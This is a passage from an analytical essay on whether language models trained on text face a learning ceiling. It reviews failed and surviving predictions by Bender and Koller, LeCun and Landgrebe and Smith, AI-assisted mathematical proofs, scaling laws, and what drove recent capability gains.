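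Continual learning means learning from new experience while keeping what one already knows. It is difficult for neural networks because they use the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a small model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned w₁ = w₂ = 1, which correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). It must now learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Training on this example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ has no effect when x₂ is 0. The old input then gives 4 instead of 2. Training on both examples together would find weights of 3 and −1, which get both answers right. But a large model has learned from far too many examples for developers to retrain it on all of them every time a user corrects it.

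Reinforcement learning alone does not solve this. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton says that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms cannot learn continually, and that superintelligent agents are several decades away. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* reports that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gives the lack of continual learning as his first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading laboratories do. The essay itself argues that a solution may be closer than Patel's forecast suggests.

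In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-weight language model edit some of its own weights. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model examined its graded answers to mathematics problems and found a pattern of internal activity that separated finished answers from those that had run out of tokens. It then edited its weights to weaken that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks that people may come to see this work as a major turning point. The work shows that a model can usefully change its own weights after training. But an employee learning a new job has to do much more than the model did here, since its edit used graded answers to fix a bad habit and added no new knowledge about the world.

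A network can still learn some things while its weights are fixed. The one that Lampinen and colleagues tested learned about each new system of variables by keeping the results of its experiments in its short-term memory. Language models can similarly use whatever is in their input, and many systems save notes to read later. A note that says "lift the drawer as you pull" could make the drawer easier for a robot or a person to open.

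Notes work best for facts that someone can state and that the system will look up when needed. Suppose a model has noted that Maria is on leave until March, and a manager asks it to plan a February launch. The request does not mention Maria, so the model may never retrieve the note. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a test of whether a model can use a fact that is only implicitly relevant, correct outdated beliefs, and combine new facts with old knowledge. Notes are also a poor substitute for skill. The child who has learned to pour could not write down how she does it, and reading "slow down sooner" would not have saved her much practice.

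Retraining can build new experience into the weights. If developers add a year of records to the training data, every copy of the next version can benefit from what happened to any copy of the last one. No group of employees can share experience this fully. But the model learns from those records only after a delay, and a company's private way of working may never be included in the training data. The best method also seems to depend on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a summary of a comparison of methods, reports that isolated factual updates, slow trends and tasks for agents each needed a different method. For agents, specially designed prompts could sometimes replace changes to the weights.

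Fixed weights therefore look like a practical ceiling, or perhaps only a delay, since nothing in the mathematics requires training to stop. Developers also have a reason to keep them fixed, because the safety tests a model passed before release might no longer apply if it kept changing afterward.

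## What did the ceiling arguments predict, and what happened?

The claim that text-based training has a ceiling is easiest to test when someone names a task that models supposedly can't learn from text. Critics of language models have named several since 2020. Models soon learned to do some of these tasks but have yet to do others. Optimists have also often been wrong in their predictions.

### The octopus and the bear

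In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and typing messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

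The octopus handles small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the words before it. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus would then reveal that it isn't B.

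The argument behind the story starts from a definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, i.e. a set of pairs (e, i) where e is what a speaker says and i is what she wants to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone should open. On this view, a learner that receives only the e's cannot learn the pairing, however many it receives. The argument is meant to cover any system trained only to predict strings, whatever its size.

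They offered outputs from GPT-2 as evidence. They gave it a prompt in which Robinson, chased by a bear and holding some sticks, asks a survivalist for advice. One of the five continuations began "Take one stick and punch the bear". Another told Robinson to hold the sticks over his head so that his heart would stop. They also had the model continue "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this sum was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM".

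The last part of that sentence was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Brown, Mann and colleagues had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict the next token, and it added two-digit numbers correctly essentially every time after being given worked examples in its prompt.

Current chatbots also give sensible advice about the bear, but they are a less direct test of Bender and Koller's argument because they have trained on people's scores of their answers and, in most cases, on images. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn some meaning from data that goes beyond the form of language.

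Whether the argument failed along with the arithmetic example depends on what kind of argument it was. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads it as a prediction that harder questions would expose a shallow understanding. Bender and Koller's paper supports this reading, since it says that the octopus's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of a grounded speaker. But the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some definitions of meaning. If meaning is a relation between language and something outside language, then a system confined to language cannot have it, however good the model is or how well it performs. That conclusion therefore doesn't predict what a text-trained model will be able to do.

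Bender and Koller named one result that would seem to contradict them. Researchers were training translation programs on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. If these programs ever matched those trained on translations, meaning would seem to be learnable from form. But Bender and Koller added that accurate translation might not require understanding. Since they could say the same of other tasks, it is hard to think of one that would change their minds.

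The same paper's more modest prediction, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects however well it used the word, has done better. The umbrella experiments by Gideoni and colleagues gave a similar result, as having the word was mostly not enough to name the object. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) was about right in arguing that text is enough for structural knowledge, while acting in the world also requires motor skills and a connection between those skills and words.

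*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that the statistics of text already contain implicit grounding. It bases this on similarities between the internal representations of different kinds of model. The similarities between text and image representations are real but coarse.

### An object on a pushed table

LeCun gave a cleaner example in 2022, in the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a text-trained model would never learn it, even if it were "GPT 5000".

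LeCun's prediction was a good one because he named a task, gave a reason and said that scale would not help, but it was wrong. Current chatbots answer the question easily, and his reason was doubtful even in 2022. Physics textbooks often include the same problem in the form of a crate that may slide on the back of a truck. Friction can accelerate the object by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. With μ = 0.3, the object moves with the table if the table accelerates at less than about 2.9 metres per second squared, and slips if it accelerates faster. Textbooks therefore cover both the obvious case, in which the object moves with the table, and the less obvious one, in which it slips.

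A correct answer to this one question is weak evidence of physical common sense, though. Transcripts of the interview are online, so a later model may have been trained on LeCun's answer. A question that put wheels under the object or replaced it with a ball would be more informative. LeCun's general claim, that text contains little of what people need to know, also does not depend on this example.

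Sceptics have been right that a high test score can mean less than it seems to. In 2018, after Google's language model BERT passed a laboratory's common-sense test, Oren Etzioni told the New York Times that machines were still a long way from human common sense, a remark Bender and Koller quote. Later experiments supported him. Niven and Kao found that BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but fell to chance when they added negated versions of the questions so that particular words no longer predicted the answers. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied heavily on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored far below chance on sentences designed to make that shortcut fail.

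### Driving lessons and late robots

LeCun's most durable example is driving. In 2022 he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a machine cannot learn to do it properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. He repeated this in the *Yann Lecun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, and added that no machine could learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher like a ten-year-old. He was still using the driving example in Seoul in October 2026.

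It has held as a claim about how much practice machines need. But driving systems learn from cameras and other sensors, not mainly from text. Their slow progress suggests that current learning methods are inefficient, but it is hardly evidence that learning from text is the cause.

Optimists have been at least as wrong about physical work. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* cites Herbert Simon's 1960s forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. It also quotes Elon Musk, who promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A computer eventually did, but decades late.

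These examples fit Moravec's paradox. Sceptics have tended to underestimate what machines would do with symbols, and optimists have tended to underestimate how hard it is for machines to handle the physical world. But people remember the predictions that failed most spectacularly, so we can't judge from these examples how often either side is right.

### Mathematics without senses

Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that all thought rests on the senses, but some people defend the view even there. They point out that many abstract ideas began as physical ones. A queue in a computer program works like a line of people waiting, and students learn to picture a vector as an arrow. They argue that the people who invented such ideas reasoned by analogy with things they had seen or handled, so a system without that experience might repeat familiar methods but could not adapt them to unfamiliar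 problems or invent new ones. They don't think a machine needs a body, since watching videos might be enough. They give little weight to medals in mathematics competitions because they consider invention the real test.

LeCun set a similar test for science. According to a summary of the Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025), he said that language models can only retrieve and regurgitate what they have read. He argued that discovery requires asking new questions as well as answering old ones.

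The best-known result against these views concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let li(x) be a standard estimate of it, the integral of 1/ln t up to x. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x of at least 2,657

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / (8π),

where the π on the right is the usual 3.14. For x = 10^12, the estimate can be off by at most about 1.1 million in a total of about 37.6 billion. A computer can check this for any particular x, but only a proof can cover all of them.

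In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked its model Claude to try to settle the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a new result on a related problem, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier.

Three months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two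 independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. Joachim Breitner created one of these checkers, and he explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that it has itself been formally verified.

It is less clear how much of the invention was Claude's. Breitner calls the proof "AI-written", while Alpöge says he discovered it "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. One of the early accounts collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work under expert guidance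 and contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October. Most of those results came from a single prompt, so it would be hard to credit them mainly to human steering.

Another of OpenAI's October results was a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. A second part of the problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Although the theory deals with fields in continuous space and time, the proof is a finite string of symbols, as human proofs are.

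OpenAI had also released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one in November, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow, but solving a problem about them doesn't teach a machine to pour water from a jug.

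Defenders of the sensory view can reply that the models' concepts came from people who have senses. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But if a model can learn those concepts by reading and then use them to prove something new, it doesn't need the experience that first inspired them. The view could survive as a narrower, untested claim that a system without senses could never have started mathematics from nothing.

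A second reply is that Claude is multimodal, so its proofs do not strictly show what text alone can teach. This is correct, although nothing in these accounts suggests that pictures helped.

Critics had asked for invention, and a valid proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before is an invention, even if nobody understands all of it. One may doubt that any human or machine understands the whole Riemann proof, because its written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge released no paper that a person could read. Torres notes that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

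### Longer tasks, and physics research

Proofs are unusual because a program can check whether they are right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a broader ability by estimating a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, while METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Most of the tasks involve software, and the time horizon does not measure performance on manual tasks.

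Results in physics research are less impressive. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. An AI agent received instructions like those a supervisor might give at the start of a project, then had up to ten hours to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. It passed a task if its numerical results satisfied a set of automatic tests and a second AI agent judged that the work met the essential requirements the physicists had written.

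The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. It passed the numerical tests about 77 times, so about 31 attempts had the right numbers but failed an essential requirement of the research.

Physicists then read all 168 attempts by another model, GPT-6 Astra. Insufficiently rigorous reasoning, such as checking a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption, contributed to 48 per cent of its failures. Poor physical intuition contributed to 34 per cent, as when it did not recognise the main source of error in an experiment. A lack of physics knowledge seldom caused its failures.

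This missing intuition resembles the know-how that Dreyfus thought machines would lack, and it fits the ceiling arguments better than anything in the mathematical record. But a physicist may learn to spot the main source of error from years of failed experiments, many of them on a computer, so it isn't clear that having a body makes the difference. The original projects also took an average of about 270 days, and no physicist attempted the tasks in ten hours for comparison. The limit also seems to be rising, since GPT-6 Astra passed 23 per cent of attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, passed 7 per cent at the same effort setting.

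### An argument from changing environments

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) think none of this progress leads to AGI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic.

The definition starts with a set of possible states, a probability measure μ on them, and a rule T that moves the system forward one step without changing those probabilities. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T maps onto itself has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the states do not split into separate regions in which the system can get stuck. Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average of a quantity f along a single history settles down to its average over all states:

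(1/n) Σ f(Tᵏx) → E[f], summing over k = 1 to n as n grows.

One sufficiently long past therefore reveals the true averages. In a non-ergodic process it may not.

Their worked example is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, which suggests growth of 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins half her rounds loses about 5 per cent a round, because her wealth is multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 on average. If many players each start with $100 and play 100 rounds, the expected wealth per player is about $13,000, because a few become very rich. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents, and only about one player in seven finishes with more than $100.

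Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. Training makes a model's average error small on a sample of data. This guarantees a small error on new data only if they come from the same distribution. People and societies keep changing in ways that depend on their own history, so the future distribution will always differ from the past one. They conclude that nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence, and that more computing power would not help.

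Landgrebe and Smith are right that learning a non-ergodic process is not guaranteed to succeed, but that doesn't make failure certain. Some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads will be either 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over both possibilities is 0.5. Yet after nine heads in ten tosses, the first coin is 9⁸ ≈ 43 million times more likely, so a learner can adapt to the coin it is observing. Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble is also easy to learn, because anyone who watches one player for a few hundred rounds can work out the two multipliers and their probabilities. They warn that the gamble does not generalise to complex systems, so it doesn't support their conclusion about those systems.

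People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Landgrebe and Smith hold that a human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. Since they are materialists, they must accept that at least one kind of physical system can do it. They answer that nobody could simulate that system, because doing so would require knowing the state of some 10^26 interacting particles. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but not to building a different system that does the same job, just as a calculator can add without simulating a human brain.

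The argument would also apply to a robot with perfect senses, so it gives no reason to prefer embodied learning to text. There is still a serious practical worry that a model with fixed weights may perform badly when its surroundings change, and no theorem guarantees otherwise.

### Do new proofs escape the contamination objection?

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence for progress, arguing that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, loses its value once the answers leak into training data or developers start optimising for the score. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored nearly 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding serious flaws in 59 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce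 some of the reference solutions from memory. On a newer benchmark that included private code, leading models initially scored about 23 per cent, although its tasks were also harder.

The leaked solutions inflated models' scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered them by rejecting correct solutions. The FrontierPhysics graders made the same kind of mistake when they wrongly failed nine of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. Correcting this raised its passes from 25 to 34. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a broken benchmark doesn't show that an ability is absent.

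This objection largely doesn't apply to the Riemann proof. No training data could have contained the answer, because nobody had one. The target was fixed in advance, and fluent writing can't get an invalid proof past a proof checker. Landgrebe and Smith predicted on 9 October that machines would be unable to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material, and six weeks later Alpöge released 17 million new lines.

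However, a famous proof is a poor guide to how often a model succeeds, since companies announce their successes and seldom count their failed attempts. FrontierPhysics does report a success rate, and the scores are low. Eighteen of its 56 tasks come from published research, so models may have seen some of that material in training, but this would mostly have raised their scores.

Mathematics also doesn't test the claim about changing environments. Whole numbers don't change, so Landgrebe and Smith can accept the Riemann proof and keep their argument. A better test would be a job in which customers, colleagues and rules keep changing, such as running a business for several years.

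### What a failed example refutes

| Year | Who | Claim | How testable | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | Fairly, though "important" is vague | It took decades longer |
| 2019 | Musk | Over a million self-driving Teslas within a year | Easily | It did not happen |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | No pure language model can add three and five | Easily | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers the same year |
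| 2020 | Bender and Koller | A system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | Not at all on some definitions of meaning | Still disputed |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller | Such a system cannot match words to objects | Easily | Mostly held in experiments with withheld concepts |
| 2022 | LeCun | No text-trained model will learn that an object moves with a pushed table | Easily | Current chatbots answer correctly |
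| 2022 | LeCun | Machines cannot learn to drive in 20 hours | Easily | LeCun was still using the example in October 2026 |
| 2025 | LeCun | Language models cannot make their own discoveries | Partly, since "own" is vague | New theorems in 2026, some with expert guidance |
| 2026 | Landgrebe and Smith | No machine will ever reach AGI | Only an AGI could refute it | Open |

An example of something text-trained models can't do usually follows from a general argument plus a further assumption. If a model then does it, at least one of the two must be wrong, but the model's success doesn't show which. LeCun's table example depended on the argument that text leaves out a lot and the assumption that it leaves out this particular fact. The assumption was false, but the argument could still be right. Bender and Koller's example, adding three and five, turned out to be stronger evidence against the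 argument behind it. They chose it because they thought arithmetic requires a system to connect words with a world of numbers. Since a text-only model can add, either it has made that connection or addition doesn't require it. In both cases, their argument no longer predicts failure at arithmetic.

Several failed predictions should count for more against a ceiling argument than one. Suppose the argument implies a 90 per cent chance that each task its defenders name will stay unsolved for five years, while a rival view implies 50 per cent. Each task solved in that time then divides the odds in favour of the ceiling by five (0.5/0.1), so three independent failures would divide them by 125. Each task that stays unsolved multiplies the odds by only 1.8 (0.9/0.5).

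But the wrong predictions were not independent. If the same improvements in training overturned several at once, those predictions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. Most of them also concerned language, mathematics and facts that someone had written down, while predictions about driving and the link between words and objects have held up longer. An argument that predicted failure everywhere has lost most of its support, but one that predicted failure only at physical skills has lost very little, because solving equations and answering questions about tables were never good tests of it.

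## What carried language models past those predictions?

GPT-3 learned to add by predicting text, and it differed from GPT-2 mainly in size. Later successes are harder to explain because since 2020 developers have also added images, tools and learning by trial and error. Critics of text-only training had said that models lacked things of this kind. If these additions produced most of the later successes, the critics were partly right about the problem, even where their predictions failed.

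### What bigger models and more text buy

Researchers call a model's average penalty per token on a sample of text its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Scaling laws describe how this loss falls as models and data grow. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D the number of training tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and got roughly E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of

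1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Making both numbers ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing power and gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

The model typically assigns the actual next token a probability of about 14 per cent at a loss of 1.94 and about 16 per cent at a loss of 1.81.

The constant E limits how well anyone can predict text, but it does not set an absolute ceiling on intelligence. No amount of text or computing power removes it, because nobody can foresee whether a writer will choose "sofa" or "couch". Even the most intelligent reader imaginable would have a loss above zero.

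The average gain of two percentage points from a hundredfold increase in computing power hides large changes on a few tokens. Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 tokens on a page are the results of sums, and that a model learns to add, so that its probability for each result rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty on each of those tokens falls by ln 9 ≈ 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 5 × 2.2/1,000 = 0.011. The drop in average loss from 1.94 to 1.81 could include about eleven improvements of this size. Training doesn't have to target addition specifically, because any skill that helps with prediction lowers the loss.

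Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly because they need many steps to go right. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The loss alone doesn't show which skills a model has gained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

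Variety in the data matters as well as quantity. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, so a model that trains on 10,000 such sums could memorise most of the answers. If the 10,000 sums instead use six-digit numbers, almost every new sum will be one the model hasn't seen, so learning to carry digits will help it much more than memorising answers.

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues made such a comparison by training small transformers to infer a hidden linear rule from a few examples. They varied the number of different rules while holding the amount of training fixed. Networks trained on few rules treated each new problem as if it followed one of those rules. Above a certain number of rules, they could also handle unfamiliar ones. This setting is much simpler than language. In their work on text and vision, Han and colleagues found that the kind of text matters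 too, since reasoning text helped more than further visual descriptions did.

### A sudden fall in loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Two METR researchers and a colleague fitted two straight lines to the losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

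Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, although the formula above implies a slowdown, since each tenfold increase in text or model size reduces the loss by less than the one before. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the losses stood at 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025, then reached 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 with an unreleased model in November. The two companies' figures are not comparable, but both fell steeply.

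Larger training runs were apparently not the main cause, at least at Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. The company still needs computing power for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. But a developer that gets more out of each token could turn a practical ceiling on learning from text into a delay.

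The size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text is small, and that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have affected the comparison. Others objected that newer models simply train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, AI researcher Vladimir Ivanov tested this objection by measuring the losses of models whose weights anyone can download on web text, code and a mixture of other material. He reports that the three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes the objection less worrying, although OpenAI's models could still differ.

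### Higher scores at the same loss

If better prediction explained all the progress, models with the same loss would have about the same abilities. They don't. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
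| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict code about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining helps too. GPT-4.5 predicts better than either model and scores 10 points above GPT-4o, though still 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Since then, better pretraining has contributed again.

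Image input can't explain the difference between GPT-4o and o3, because GPT-4o already accepted pictures. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an experiment that used no images. DeepSeek took a text-only model and applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, rose from about 16 to 71 per cent, with no change to the text it had learned from beforehand.

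Learning from the results of their own attempts made a large difference to the models, as Silver and Sutton would expect. This supports part of the sceptics' case, but, as with AlphaProof, the learning required neither senses nor a body.

Ivanov estimated what share of the progress came from outside pretraining. He fitted a formula to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and release date. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so he puts the share at 52 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75.

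"About half" is a reasonable summary for these models, but it is unclear what it is half of. The release date is a proxy for everything except the loss that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps more practice on benchmark-style questions. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' models.

### Dividing the credit

One obstacle to identifying the cause is that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index. Progress sped up at about the same time on three of Epoch AI's four measures. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The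 lack of tools may also have contributed.

Comparing companies gives a little evidence about what made models improve faster. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The gap in dates would make sense if each speed-up followed the large-scale adoption of reinforcement learning. But many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with the company's research, and two companies are too few to decide between these explanations.

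The harder problem is that the causes interact. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successes more likely to recur, so the model must sometimes succeed in the first place. Suppose a program scores 64 attempts at a problem. A model that solves it one time in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a model that solves it one time in 10,000 has less than a 1 per cent chance of producing any success to learn from. The same reinforcement learning therefore helps a lot after good pretraining and hardly at all after bad pretraining. Ivanov's formula adds the two contributions, so it can't represent this dependence.

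*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge, later training as the way the model gains access to it, and the surrounding software as the means of applying it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, likewise thinks the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. These descriptions fit the 64 attempts well, but they fit AlphaProof less well because it learned mostly from its own checked proofs.

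Tools change what a test measures. A model that writes a program to multiply two long numbers needs to know when to multiply, but it doesn't need to be good at multiplying. Knowing when to multiply is a real ability, which people also need when they use calculators, but a correct answer obtained this way isn't evidence that the model learned arithmetic from text prediction alone.

The contribution of images is the least certain. GPT-3 and Chinchilla disproved some predictions without them, and DeepSeek's result shows that large gains in mathematical reasoning don't require them. A fair test would be to train two models, one with images and one without, keep computing power and everything else the same, and compare them on problems that contain no pictures. Comparing the scores of today's leading models can't replace such a test, because those models differ in too many other ways.

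### When the text runs out

LeCun's estimate of 20 to 30 trillion tokens for nearly all public text is low. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion, adjusting for quality and for training on good text more than once. The supply is finite under either estimate, and developers have already used a large part of the lower figure.

By Hoffmann's formula, training on more text, no matter how much, could lower the loss of a model already trained on 30 trillion tokens by only about 0.07. That is still about six times the improvement from learning to add in the example above, so the rare subjects that appear only in the missing text could matter a lot.

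Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Generating this text can bring out consequences of what a model has already learned, but it can't supply physical details the model never learned, such as how a particular kitchen drawer sticks. A checker can reject the mistakes, so if a model writes a hundred proofs and three are valid, those three are useful training material.

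Synthetic data therefore works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Checking whether a description of pouring is correct requires a good simulator or a physical test. The shortage of text is likely to limit models most in the areas people have written least about, as Browning and LeCun would expect.

### Borrowed experience and borrowed concepts

One explanation of why models can learn so much from text is that billions of people with bodies wrote it. A recipe that says to knead dough until it springs back records what many cooks learned by handling dough. The reader gets the conclusion without the practice, and a model that reads millions of such conclusions can combine them as no single person could. On this account, text can substitute for experience wherever people have written their conclusions down.

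Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that language supplies abstractions a learner would be unlikely to invent alone. Few people, if any, could invent number words, but children easily learn existing ones. People who grow up without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that counts. A vocabulary is in this sense a collection of discoveries that earlier generations made and tested, so a learner that learns to predict how words are used also learns some of the structure of the world.

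Their evidence comes partly from people who lack language. Deaf children who have had no conventional sign language do worse on tests of spatial reasoning and of understanding other people's thoughts. These children also miss much ordinary conversation and teaching, so language itself may not be the only cause. Experiments that keep everything else the same give more direct evidence. In these experiments, people learn a category more easily if it has a name, and they have more trouble learning rules when researchers interfere with their use of language.

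Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from brain scans. The regions that respond to sentences are not active when people do arithmetic or think about others' actions, so the group regards language as a tool for communication rather than thought. Lupyan and colleagues reply that a person might acquire an ability with the help of language and, after practice, use it without activating the language regions. This reply is fair, but it makes brain scans of adults poor evidence for either side.

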